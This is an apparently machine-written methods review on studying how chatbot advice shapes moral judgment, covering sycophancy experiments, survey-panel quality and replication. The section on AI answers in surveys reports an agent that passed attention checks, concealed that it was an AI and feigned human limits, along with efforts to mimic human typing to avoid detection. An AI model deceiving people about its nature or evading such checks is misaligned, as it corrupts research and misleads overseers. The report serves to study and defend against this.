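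The experiment deceived the forum's users about traumatic subjects without their consent or the moderators' knowledge. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. Its ethics committee had recommended changes, but they were not legally binding. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and that the researchers decided not to publish their results.

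Participants in the study by Velez and colleagues agreed to take part and knew that they might encounter persuasive information, but did not know what the chatbot would argue. This middle course is much easier to defend, though the warning may have made some people more sceptical than ordinary users.

The studies that would tell us most about lasting harm are the hardest to justify, even when participants consent. A voter misled about basic income can change her mind later with little harm done. But if researchers gave Mira a sycophantic chatbot for six months, she might lose several friends, and those friends would never have agreed to take part.

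### Asking people during the day

Most long studies still rely on what participants report. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness and dependence with questionnaires, and Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants to rate their own social lives. When satisfaction falls but time spent with others doesn't, it is hard to tell whether people's relationships got worse or whether they started judging the same relationships more harshly. Ibrahim and colleagues favour the second explanation.

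Experience sampling makes such reports less vulnerable to forgetting. Researchers send short questions about the last hour to participants' phones at random moments. In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) used this method with 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada. They asked five times a day for three days whether participants had done, received, witnessed or heard about anything moral or immoral. Of the 13,240 reports they collected, 28.9% described such an event, or about three events per person.

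In a study by Hofmann and colleagues, participants who had been treated well were more likely than average to do something good later that day. Those who had done something good themselves were more likely to do something bad later. The study did not control who received a kindness, so these links may not be causal. But researchers could combine its method with random assignment by giving people different versions of a chatbot and asking each day about quarrels, apologies and broken promises. Reports on such varied situations could also provide evidence about moral values. Such a study would need many participants, since most events in any three days would have nothing to do with a chatbot.

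Asking people often about their wrongdoing still misses whatever they don't recognise as wrong. If a chatbot gradually convinced Mira that cancelling on friends was fine, she would stop reporting it, and her record would seem to improve as her standards fell. Researchers could partly avoid this by asking what she did, such as whether she cancelled on anyone that day, and judging it themselves.

They could also record what people say. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* measured how often 542 people used moral language, based on brief snippets of sound their phones had recorded throughout the day. Such a recording might catch Mira apologising to her friend over the phone, but it would miss an apology sent by text and everything she typed to the chatbot beforehand.

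## Whether effects shrink when people talk to the AI about their own lives

Even a single ordinary conversation differs from a vignette, because people talk about their own quarrels, answer back and remember things they haven't told the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues asked participants the same questions after vignettes and after live conversations, so their paper is the most direct check on whether vignettes accurately measure the size of an AI's effect.

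### Two vignette studies and a live one

In the two vignette studies, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes. Cheng and colleagues adapted these from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing ones where the forum had decided against the poster but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. In one dispute, three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage, someone tells relatives at Christmas that their wife is six weeks pregnant. The sister-in-law finds out and cries for the rest of the day. Each participant read a single reply, which either praised the poster's thoughtfulness or called the announcement inconsiderate.

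The first vignette study also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply. Neither difference detectably changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Participants trusted the reply more when they thought a person had written it, but it didn't have more influence on them.

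For the live study, Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people and screened out 881. They kept people who remembered a conflict "very similar" to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a party or visiting an ex's art show without telling a partner. The final 800 discussed their conflict over eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both had to be polite and empathetic, and neither could suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about it.

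The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after the affirming AI than after the disapproving one. The last two columns divide the live effect by each vignette effect.

| Outcome | First vignette study | Second vignette study | Live chat | Live as share of first | Live as share of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 | 50% | 66% |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 | 37% | 47% |
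| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 | 73% | 64% |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 | 72% | 51% |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 | 91% | 63% |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 | 74% | 66% |

Every effect has the same direction in all three studies but is smaller in the live chat. Chance is unlikely to explain the smaller effects on the two moral outcomes. Based on the published confidence intervals, the 37% could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%, and the 66% from 46% to 87%, but none of the four ranges reaches 100%.

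### Why the ratio is not a discount rate

The ratio in the table runs from 37% to 91% depending on the outcome, which suggests that researchers can't get the effect on real users by multiplying any vignette result by a fixed number such as 0.4 or 0.5.

The ratio also depends on which vignette study is used for the numerator. The first study's effects of 2.07 and 1.34 were for the machine-like replies. The second study used the same replies, with some participants believing a person had written them, and its effects were about a quarter smaller. Because the two studies differed that much with the same text, a ratio based on either is rough.

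The ratios also depend on the units. In standard deviations, the effects on willingness to repair were roughly 0.85, 0.63 and 0.26, which lowers the ratios from 37% and 47% to about 30% and 41%. Answers varied more in the live study, probably because each participant had a different quarrel in mind.

More importantly, Cheng and colleagues ran separate studies for people who imagined a quarrel and people who discussed one, rather than randomly assigning people to do one or the other. The studies differed in several ways.

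The vignettes used quarrels in which the crowd had judged the poster to be in the wrong. For the live study, Cheng and colleagues looked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts instead, partly to avoid distressing anyone. The kind of quarrel made a large difference. People who discussed leaving someone out were 0.67 points more willing to make amends than those who discussed interfering in someone else's business, a bigger gap than the 0.49 points between the two AIs.

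The replies also differed. In the pregnancy vignette, the reply opened by telling participants that they were, or were not, in the wrong. According to Stanford's (2026) account of the research, the AIs rarely wrote that a user was "right" and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language. People may adopt a blunt verdict more readily than a hint.

Participants in the live study also had much more exposure to the AI, with eight turns instead of one reply. If moral influence works like political persuasion, this should have made the live effect larger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and conversations with GPT-4.5 were 52% more persuasive. Other evidence is less clear. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) found the two formats about equally effective,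 and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between eight tests of single messages and four of interactive exchanges. None of the three suggests that conversation itself weakens an AI's influence.

This makes it more likely that the effect shrank because of what people were talking about. Someone asked to imagine the Christmas announcement forms an opinion about it only a minute before the AI gives its own. Mira has been going over her cancelled dinner for a week. She knows how often the friend has let her down and how the friend sounded on the phone, and she has probably settled on a view. The AI's opinion is a large part of what the vignette participant has to go on, but only one of many things Mira can consider.

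If that is the explanation, the effect should shrink more for a grievance someone has held for years than for an awkward remark made that morning. Nobody has tested this. The live study used past quarrels, so it may have understated the effect on people who turn to a chatbot while still making up their minds.

### Criticism of imagined and real behaviour

Cheng and colleagues also report their effects as percentages, which readers can combine with the regression tables to estimate each group's average on the seven-point scales.

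| Study | In the right, after disapproval | In the right, after affirmation | Willing to repair, after disapproval | Willing to repair, after affirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vignette study | 3.3 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Second vignette study | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Live chat | 4.1 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

People whom the AI affirmed felt about equally in the right whether the quarrel was imaginary or their own. Almost all of the difference between imaginary and real quarrels came from people whom the AI criticised. They accepted that they had behaved badly when the quarrel was imaginary, but rated themselves near the middle of the scale when the AI criticised something they had really done.

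The most obvious explanation is that people defend their own conduct more than the conduct of a character they were asked to play. If so, the vignettes mostly exaggerated the effect of criticism and may have been fairly accurate about flattery. But participants in the live study may also have had better justification for what they did, since their conflicts were ambiguous by design. The pattern also does not hold for willingness to repair, where the higher average was lower in the live study than in the vignettes and the lower average was higher.

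### Affirming compared with what?

Because Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, their results combine two effects. If A is the average rating after affirmation, D after disapproval and N after a neutral reply, then the reported effect is:

A − D = (A − N) + (N − D)

The first bracket is the effect of affirmation and the second is the effect of withholding disapproval.

The affirming AI was also more realistic than the disapproving one. Cheng and colleagues gave ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 the participants' side of the conversations, along with the replies so far, and both models endorsed the users' actions about as often as the affirming AI did. The disapproving AI resembled no commercial product. The experiment therefore compares something like a normal chatbot of 2025 with an unusually stern one, and it would be just as accurate to say that stern chatbots make people more willing to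 apologise as to say that sycophantic chatbots make them less willing.

Besides the three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, ran a preregistered experiment with 1,099 people that compared affirming and neutral AI after one conversation. The affirming AI did not lead people to blame the other person more or make them worse at taking that person's perspective. If half the participants talked to each AI, an experiment of this size would usually detect an effect of about 0.17 standard deviations or more, so a large effect of affirmation on blame is unlikely.

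The two results are compatible with the first bracket being close to zero, which would mean that disapproval produced nearly all of the effect in the earlier study. They don't establish this, because the experiments asked different questions. People can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else. The affirming reply to the pregnancy vignette encourages this, since it says the poster did nothing wrong and that it is normal for the sister-in-law to be upset. A participant persuaded by it would score higher on Cheng and colleagues' scale but no higher on a measure of blame.

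Participants may also have taken the neutral AI's replies as quiet approval, as Cheng and colleagues found people often do. If so, comparing it with an affirming AI would understate the effect of affirmation. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the model remove validating language in a second pass. In another of their experiments, people rated the affirming AI well above the neutral one for recognising their strengths (d = 0.73), so they could tell the two apart. The neutral replies may still have conveyed mild approval.

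The two papers are more consistent on perspective-taking. Cheng and colleagues suspect that sycophantic AI discourages apologies by keeping attention on the user, and fewer than 10% of their affirming AI's messages mentioned the other person's point of view. The disapproving AI mentioned it much more often. Affirmation did not reduce perspective-taking compared with a neutral AI, so the disapproving AI may have added a consideration people would otherwise have missed, rather than the affirming AI removing one.

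For other outcomes, both bounds on the effect may be well above zero. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. However, this is evidence about opinions rather than personal moral judgments, such as whether someone owes a friend an apology.

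The experiments support the conclusion that whether an AI sides with people or against them changes how right they feel about a real quarrel and how willing they say they are to repair it. Nobody has yet shown that a single flattering conversation has these effects compared with a neutral one. A company that replaced flattery with neutrality might get much less than the 0.49-point improvement in willingness to repair. To get the full improvement, it might have to build a chatbot that sometimes tells users they were wrong.

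### The human comparator

Cheng and colleagues' widely quoted finding is that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do, but that figure appears to be an average of three gaps in percentage points. On general requests for advice, the 11 AI models affirmed the user in about 87% of the replies that took a clear side, compared with 39% for humans. AI therefore affirmed users more than twice as often on these requests, which the 49% figure obscures. However, the comparison leaves out replies that took no clear side, which were most of the replies from both humans and AI.

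The gap was 51 points on the Reddit disputes, but the researchers had selected posts where people had judged the poster to be in the wrong, which fixed the human rate at zero. The third set contained statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. When the models took a clear side, they endorsed 47% of these statements.

The choice of humans as the baseline led to an exchange in *Science* in July 2026. Among other criticisms, Meng argued that humans are likely to be sycophantic too, as quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says (2026). In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues say that the right baseline depends on the role people expect the AI to play. An editor and a neutral outsider should agree with someone at different rates, and users often treat one chatbot as both. They concede that any single human baseline is therefore imperfect.

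The chatbot's effect on Mira depends on whom she would have asked instead. If that is a sister who always takes her side, the chatbot may change very little. We can't measure that effect by comparing the chatbot with a stern AI or a panel of strangers on Reddit.

### A human name and a typing indicator

Cheng and colleagues' vignettes at least showed every effect in the right direction. Another study, *Vignettes or Bots* (Schuetzler, Wells and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a human name and a typing indicator make a chatbot seem more human. Some participants saw a vignette of a chat, and others talked to the chatbot themselves. Both cues made the chatbot seem more human in the vignettes, but neither had a detectable effect in live conversation.

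Unlike Cheng and colleagues' separate studies, this design compares the two formats within one experiment. But Evans and Brandt's objection to the mouse experiment also applies here, and the live effect might be smaller rather than absent.

A likely reason is that a name is one of the few things to notice in a vignette, while in a conversation people can judge the chatbot by whether it understands them. The same reasoning applies to a moral verdict, which stands out more in a one-paragraph reply than in eight turns about a quarrel the user knows well.

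Researchers originally chose vignettes for practical reasons, not because they thought them better than conversations. In a 2024 research plan, Schuetzler, Grimshaw and Giboney explain that working chatbots used to be very hard to build, so researchers showed people screenshots instead. Language models have cut the work from months to hours, which removes much of the practical reason for using vignettes to study chatbots. Robotics researchers have kept using recorded scenarios for similar reasons of cost and control, although Lee, Sakashita and Ricci note that viewers are often passive.

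### When a vignette can replace a conversation

A vignette is a reasonable substitute when researchers want to compare how far two replies push judgment in a given direction, or to test whether a label such as "written by AI" matters to someone reading advice. It may be the better method for studying people who only hear about a quarrel, such as Mira's mutual friends.

Vignettes are a poor way to measure how much a chatbot affects people in their own quarrels. In Cheng and colleagues' research, effects were between one and a half and nearly three times as large in the vignettes as in the live chats. Vignettes may also mislead about who is most easily influenced. In the first vignette study, affirmation had a stronger effect on how right people felt if they had a favourable attitude to AI, but the live study found no reliable sign of this. A fixed reply also can't show what happens when users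 argue back, which matters because Claude was sycophantic twice as often in conversations where they did.

Live studies also have limits. Participants in the live study had to complete eight turns to be paid, and many people would have stopped sooner without that requirement. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about their persuasion experiments, in which conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. It is hard to get people to pay attention for that long outside a paid survey.

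The live study also didn't measure what participants actually did. It measured willingness to repair by averaging participants' agreement with three statements, which said that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change certain things about themselves. Agreeing that one should apologise is partly a moral judgment and only partly an intention. The conflicts were in the past, so some participants may have made up long ago and had nothing left to repair.

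The letters to the other person look closer to real behaviour, but Cheng and colleagues describe asking for them only in the vignette studies. So the 75% and 50% who apologised or admitted fault were writing to invented people, and had been told to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong. The 800 participants in the live study had a real person to apologise to, but nobody checked whether any of them got in touch.

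## Whether online respondents are attentive, unprompted and human

Most online experiments on AI advice rely on paid participants whom the researchers never meet. Some may click through the vignette about Mira's quarrel without reading it, some may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, and others may paste the questions into a chatbot. Random assignment spreads such people evenly across the groups, but their answers still aren't evidence about anyone's moral judgment.

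### Who answers, and for how much

Researchers usually recruit respondents through crowdsourcing panels, pools of people who have signed up to do short tasks for money. The best known was Amazon's Mechanical Turk, or MTurk. According to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), it had more than 500,000 workers, who often earned only a few cents per task. Amazon shut it down on 30 September 2026, but many published findings still rely on data from its workers.

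Prolific, a London company, has more than 200,000 participants, most of whom heard about it from friends or on social media. It checks their identity and admits people from a waiting list based on which groups researchers need. Researchers must pay at least £6 or $8 an hour, though Prolific recommends £9 or $12 and warns that low pay attracts a narrower range of people. Krügel and colleagues paid $1.25 for five minutes, or $15 an hour.

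Prolific doesn't accept anyone under 18, so studies that recruit there can't include teenagers who ask chatbots about their friendships. People in many poorer countries can't join either, and every panel like it misses people who have no interest in filling in surveys for money. Panel members may also know chatbots unusually well, since AI companies use some of the same panels to train and test their models.

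These gaps matter most for estimating how many people hold a view. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* draws that conclusion by comparing samples of volunteers with panels recruited at random, using surveys from 2021. The gaps matter less for estimating average effects. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* gave 13,053 people the same survey, which included two experiments on how wording changes answers. A summary of the study reports that both effects appeared in all nine samples. However, one of the effects differed by party, race and age only in the more representative samples, and weighting the other samples to match the population did not recover those differences. A panel may therefore be good enough to show that AI advice shifts judgments on average, but not to show whose judgments it shifts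 most.

### What attention checks catch

An attention check is a question with a known right answer, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree". In the nine-sample study, respondents in the samples that best matched the population often answered less carefully, but two checks near the start improved the quality of answers without making the samples less representative. Early checks also avoid a problem in the first bridge experiment, where Krügel and colleagues excluded people for failing questions about the advice.

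Failing a check doesn't prove that someone is a fraud or a bot, because honest people's attention also wanders. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, examined a widely repeated claim that only 2.6% of an MTurk sample was valid. Attention checks removed only 16 of the 529 respondents, while 193 were ineligible and 136 failed a quiz about the consent form.

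Some dishonest respondents do read the questions. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Leib Litman, a cofounder of the panel company CloudResearch, and colleagues on suspicious MTurk accounts. They showed the account holders pictures of things that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant ("brinjal" in India). The account holders gave the Indian name 96% of the time, and video interviews confirmed that apparent bots were people, often with poor English, who took surveys for the money. They said yes more often than no and guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, so their answers weren't random. Someone who answers like that could also repeat a chatbot's verdict without thinking about it.

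Estimates of bad data vary with the panel and with what researchers count.

| Measure | Mechanical Turk | Other panels |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive, by CloudResearch's own figures | 30–50% | 10–15% on its Connect panel |
| Failed tests for AI (Zhang and colleagues) | 40% | 10% on CloudResearch, 6% on Prolific |
| Flagged as automated (Gordon and colleagues) | 11–16% | 1% or less |

The first row comes from CloudResearch's *Ensuring Data Quality in Online Experiments*, which advertises the panel that does better. The other two come from studies of a newer problem.

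### Answers written by AI

Some survey respondents use a chatbot to word an answer, and others have it complete the whole survey. In one sample of Prolific users from 2024, 34.3% said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Prolific advertises its participants as "100% human", but *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) argues that such reports show this promise is under growing threat.

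Studies of AI advice are especially vulnerable to participants using AI on their own. If participants in the group without advice ask a chatbot about the trolley problem, the study no longer compares advice with no advice. If a participant has an AI agent complete a live-chat study, the researchers record a conversation between two chatbots about a made-up quarrel.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that takes surveys on its own. The agent used OpenAI's o4-mini model and answered consistently as an invented person with a given age, income, education and political party. In 300 runs through 20 attention checks, it made 10 errors, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also concealed that it was an AI. When a question told humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17. It declined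 97.7% of the tasks that few people could do, such as reciting the Constitution.

Running the agent cost about five cents per survey, and Westwood gives $1.50 as a standard payment, so the incentive for fraud is obvious. But the pass rate shows only that questions can't keep such agents out. Westwood also wrote software to imitate human typing and mouse movements, but generated the 300 sets of answers without it to save time. The experiment therefore did not test whether a panel that monitors behaviour would catch the agent, or whether the agent could get and keep an account.

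### How common such answers are

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, developed tests that separate verified humans from AI agents, then used them on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of the failures online must therefore be false alarms. If every agent fails and people online fail as often as people in person, the share of agents c on Prolific satisfies:

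c + 0.024(1 − c) = 0.06

This gives a c of about 4%, and the same calculation gives about 8% for CloudResearch. Both figures are too high if people at home are more careless than people being watched, and too low if some agents pass.

Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found far fewer. Among 5,200 respondents on 10 platforms, they detected agents in 11–16% of MTurk responses and in 1% or less elsewhere. The flagged answers were poor, but real AI agents that took the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon and colleagues therefore think they mostly caught older, scripted bots. They also found that differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform mattered several times more than AI.

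Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study in which Prolific's detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. Prolific funded the study. With samples of this size, the true error rates could still be as high as 2% or 3%. The detector might also do worse against an agent designed to evade it. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the tool, because Prolific hasn't released it.

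The panel companies mainly reply that an AI agent's ability to complete a study doesn't show that agents are common among participants. CloudResearch says it requires a government ID and a matching selfie, then tracks mouse movements, typing rhythms and other signals. An ID check makes it hard to open hundreds of false accounts, but it doesn't stop someone from verifying their identity and letting an agent do the work. In the open letter *The AI agent debate in online research*, Prolific's chief executive Phelim Bradley (2026) accepts that the threat is real but considers inattentive people the more urgent problem. By Bradley's figures, after researchers discard bad responses, each good one costs $8.26 on panels that recruit and manage their own participants and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell access to other panels.

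Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood's work fails to distinguish between people who get help from AI, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that survive in a panel without help. Only the third would justify calling the threat existential, and they say nobody has demonstrated it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their letter. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinction is sound. Their complaint that Westwood withheld the code is less fair. In a draft of the paper, Westwood reports releasing the code that generates the answers and withholding only the scripts that submit them to a survey.

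The two prevalence studies give estimates of about 1% to 4% for Prolific. These may soon be out of date, because agents are improving quickly and people who cheated on MTurk now have a reason to move to other platforms.

### What contamination does to an estimate

Suppose that a share c of respondents are machines, that the treatment shifts their answers by b, and that it shifts people's answers by t. The study then finds:

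(1 − c)t + cb

If the true effect among humans is 0.20 and 10% of respondents are machines, the measured effect is 0.18 when the machines don't react at all and 0.28 when they react by 1.00. Recruiting more participants doesn't reduce this error. People who answer without reading barely react, so they usually make an effect look smaller, but AI agents can make it look larger.

Westwood's agent, for example, took a known experiment in which people read about a possible American strike on another country and say whether they support it. In an earlier human sample, 50% supported the strike if the country was not a democracy and 41% if it was, a gap of 9 points. The agent supported it 57% and 23% of the time, a gap of 34. If one respondent in ten were such an agent, the study would find a gap of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 34 = 11.5 points. In a second experiment, about welfare, the agent exaggerated the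 effect by only 3 points, so researchers can't assume one value of b for every study.

Researchers can still work out the limits. In the follow-up bridge experiment, ChatGPT's advice with reasons produced a gap of 43 points. The table shows what the gap among real people would be if a study run today produced the same result.

| Share of machines | If machines ignore the advice | If machines always follow it |
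|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43 points | 42 points |
| 4% | 45 points | 41 points |
| 10% | 48 points | 37 points |
| 40% | 72 points | 5 points |

At the rates measured on the better panels, machines answering as participants could not account for an effect this large, but they could account for a small one. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the main findings in the three-week study of sycophantic AI, could come entirely from machines if they made up 10% of the sample and their answers shifted by two standard deviations.

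### When participants guess the purpose

Westwood's agent exaggerated the effect in the strike experiment partly because it could infer the hypothesis, which it guessed correctly in at least 84% of runs. Human participants may guess too, and the resulting demand effects are a long-standing concern in all kinds of experiments.

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), the economists de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth proposed measuring demand effects, the changes in participants' answers caused by hints about what researchers expect, by deliberately making them stronger. Researchers tell one random group that they expect participants to choose a high number, and another that they expect a low one. If these messages influence participants more than any hints they would have picked up on their own, the average answer without demand effects lies between the two groups' averages. The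 economists tried this on 11 standard tasks, including dividing money with a stranger and reporting a private result honestly. The two groups differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations when participants were only told what the researchers expected, and by about 0.6 when they were told that choosing a certain way would do the researchers a favour.

To put limits on a treatment effect, researchers send both messages to both the treated and the untreated group. The lowest plausible effect is the treated group's average under the "low" message minus the untreated group's average under the "high" message, and the highest is the reverse. Cheng and colleagues' live chats, for example, shifted people's sense of being in the right by about 0.63 standard deviations. If the averages from the 11 tasks applied there, the limits would be:

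- with a stated expectation: 0.63 ± 0.13, or 0.50 to 0.76
- with a request for a favour: 0.63 ± 0.6, or 0.03 to 1.23

The first range leaves a substantial effect, but the second almost reaches zero. So it matters a great deal whether an ordinary study puts as much pressure on participants as a direct request does. De Quidt and colleagues thought most studies put on much less.

Political scientists have found even smaller effects in surveys. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. This didn't change the results, and even paying people to answer as the researchers hoped didn't consistently change them. One of the five was the experiment on military strikes, whose participants are the human sample compared with Westwood's agent. The reassuring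 result about people therefore doesn't extend to AI agents that take their place.

In a typical survey experiment, someone who wants to confirm the hypothesis has to work out how they would have answered in the other group and then move away from that answer. Mummolo and Peterson concluded that participants aren't good at this, but their finding may not extend to AI moral advice. When ChatGPT has just said that pushing the stranger is right, a helpful participant only needs to agree, which makes the advice look more influential than it is.

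On the other hand, in the strongest version of de Quidt and colleagues' test, the request came from the researchers, who were paying the participants. In these experiments the advice comes from a chatbot, which participants may not want to please. Venerina and colleagues' participants hardly ever said one thing aloud to an AI and wrote another in private, although they often did so with a human crowd. It is also not obvious that a participant who wants to help the researchers would agree with the chatbot, since a study of AI advice could just as well be a test of whether people think for themselves.

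The method used on the 11 tasks could show how much of the bridge gap comes from demand effects. Researchers would tell some participants that they expect people to follow the AI's advice and others that they expect people to reject it. If the gap stayed near 43 points under both messages, demand effects would explain little of it.

### Why simulated participants are no substitute

If panels are hard to trust, researchers could instead simulate participants openly by asking a language model how people of various ages and backgrounds would answer. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines when such simulations support valid conclusions.

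Researchers usually justify substituting AI models for human respondents by pointing out that models have matched human results before. In one test covering 156 psychology and management experiments, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Researchers can't determine whether AI advice changes moral judgment with a method that finds an effect almost regardless of whether one exists. Models also tend to overestimate the size of effects.

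Schröder and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the wording of 30 moral scenarios and found that the models' ratings then matched people's less well. A close match on published scenarios may partly reflect models having seen similar text in training. Vignette experiments depend on small changes of wording, such as whether Mira cancelled an hour or a week before the dinner, so a model that misjudges what such a change means to people will get the treatment effect wrong.

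Hullman and colleagues see two legitimate uses. Researchers can try out a design on a model first, to find confusing instructions or choose which version to test on people. They can also combine many simulated answers with a smaller number of human ones and use the human answers to correct the model. In its simplest form, the corrected estimate is:

model's estimate from the large simulated sample + (human result − model's result) where both answered

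Suppose a model predicts that advice will shift judgments by 40 points. Researchers also test 300 people and find a shift of 25 points, where the model predicts 38. The correction is 25 − 38 = −13, so the corrected estimate is 40 − 13 = 27. If the method's assumptions hold, it gives an unbiased estimate and may need fewer participants than a purely human study. How many fewer depends on how well the model predicts people's judgments, and the 300 must still be attentive humans who answered for themselves.

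## Whether the findings would replicate: lessons from moral psychology

Even when participants are human and attentive, an experiment can report an effect that other researchers fail to find when they repeat it. A direct replication repeats a study with methods as close as possible to the original ones. Other teams have had little time to replicate the experiments on AI advice, and the same three researchers ran both Krügel and colleagues' original study and its follow-up about the bridge. But psychologists have spent more than a decade repeating older studies of moral judgment and cheating, and their results suggest which kinds of finding to trust.

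*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and O'Donnell, 2018), one of the largest replication efforts, tested 28 findings from across psychology with 15,305 participants in 36 countries and territories. Only 15 of the 28 produced a significant effect in the original direction. Whether people took part online or in a laboratory made little difference, which is encouraging for online research. Results varied much more with the effect being tested.

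### Why findings fail to replicate

Suppose a chatbot makes people judge others more leniently, by 0.2 standard deviations. A researcher compares 20 people who have talked to it with 20 who haven't. The measured difference will vary by chance from one experiment to the next, with a standard error of √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.32. To be statistically significant by the usual standard, it must be at least about twice that, or 0.64. An accurate measurement of 0.2 therefore won't be significant, and any significant result will be at least three times the true size.

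Larger samples reduce the exaggeration. The table uses an assumed true effect of 0.2 throughout, and the last column leaves out the few significant results that have the wrong sign.

| People in each group | Chance of a significant result | Smallest significant effect | Average significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9% | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 17% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 29% | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 400 | 81% | 0.14 | 0.22 |

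Statisticians call the chance in the second column a study's power. With 20 people in each group, the researcher will usually get no significant result, and any significant result will on average make the effect look almost four times its true size. With 400, as in Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the exaggeration is slight. Low power also makes it hard to learn much from a result that isn't significant, as the argument over the mouse experiment showed.

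If researchers published everything, the many nonsignificant results would pull the average estimate back to 0.2. But journals prefer significant results, and researchers often don't write up the others. Someone who reads only the published studies with 20 people per group might conclude that the chatbot has a large effect.

Flexible analysis can produce a significant result even when there is no effect. A researcher studying Mira's quarrel could ask people about blame, guilt, forgiveness, punishment and apologies. If the chatbot affected none of these and the five answers were unrelated, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%, rather than the usual 5%. Researchers can also choose whom to exclude, which groups to combine and when to stop recruiting. This needn't involve dishonesty, since each choice can seem reasonable to someone who has already seen the data.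 Preregistration, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, limits these choices.

*Many Labs 2* includes a clear case of an inflated effect. In the original study, 77 people imagined sharing a limited water supply with others. Those who read about "consumers" trusted the others less to save water than those who read about "individuals" (d = 0.87). In the replication, with 6,608 people, d was 0.12. The replication counts as successful because the effect was significant and in the same direction, but the effect was only about a seventh of its original size.

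### Findings that shrank or disappeared

Several well-known findings about morality did worse than that. In the table, a positive d means an effect in the direction the original study reported.

| Reported finding | Original sample | Original result | Replication sample | Replication result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading words about cleanliness softens moral judgments | 40 | d = 0.60 | 208 | d = 0.01 |
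| Washing one's hands softens moral judgments | 43 | d = 0.85 | 126 | d = −0.01 |
| Writing about one's good qualities reduces giving to charity | 46 | $1.07 given, against $2.71 | 940 | No effect detected |
| Recalling the Ten Commandments reduces cheating | 229 | d = 0.48 | 4,674 | d = −0.04 |
| Signing a form at the top reduces cheating | 101 | 37% cheated, against 79% | 1,235 | No effect detected |

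Simone Schnall and colleagues published the two cleanliness experiments in 2008. In the first, students unscrambled sentences, some containing words such as "pure" and "washed", and then judged acts such as keeping the money from a lost wallet. In the second, students watched a disgusting film clip, and some washed their hands before judging the same acts. The first effect fell just short of statistical significance, while the second was clearly significant.

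David Johnson and colleagues repeated both experiments in 2014 with Schnall's materials. Schnall objected that many people in the replications had chosen the harshest ratings, which left little room for a difference between the groups. Johnson and colleagues allowed for this in a further analysis and still found no effect.

Other researchers had reported that people judge an act more harshly when they feel disgust from an unrelated source, such as a bad smell or an unpleasant film. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished experiments on this idea and found an average effect of only 0.11. The average was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones.

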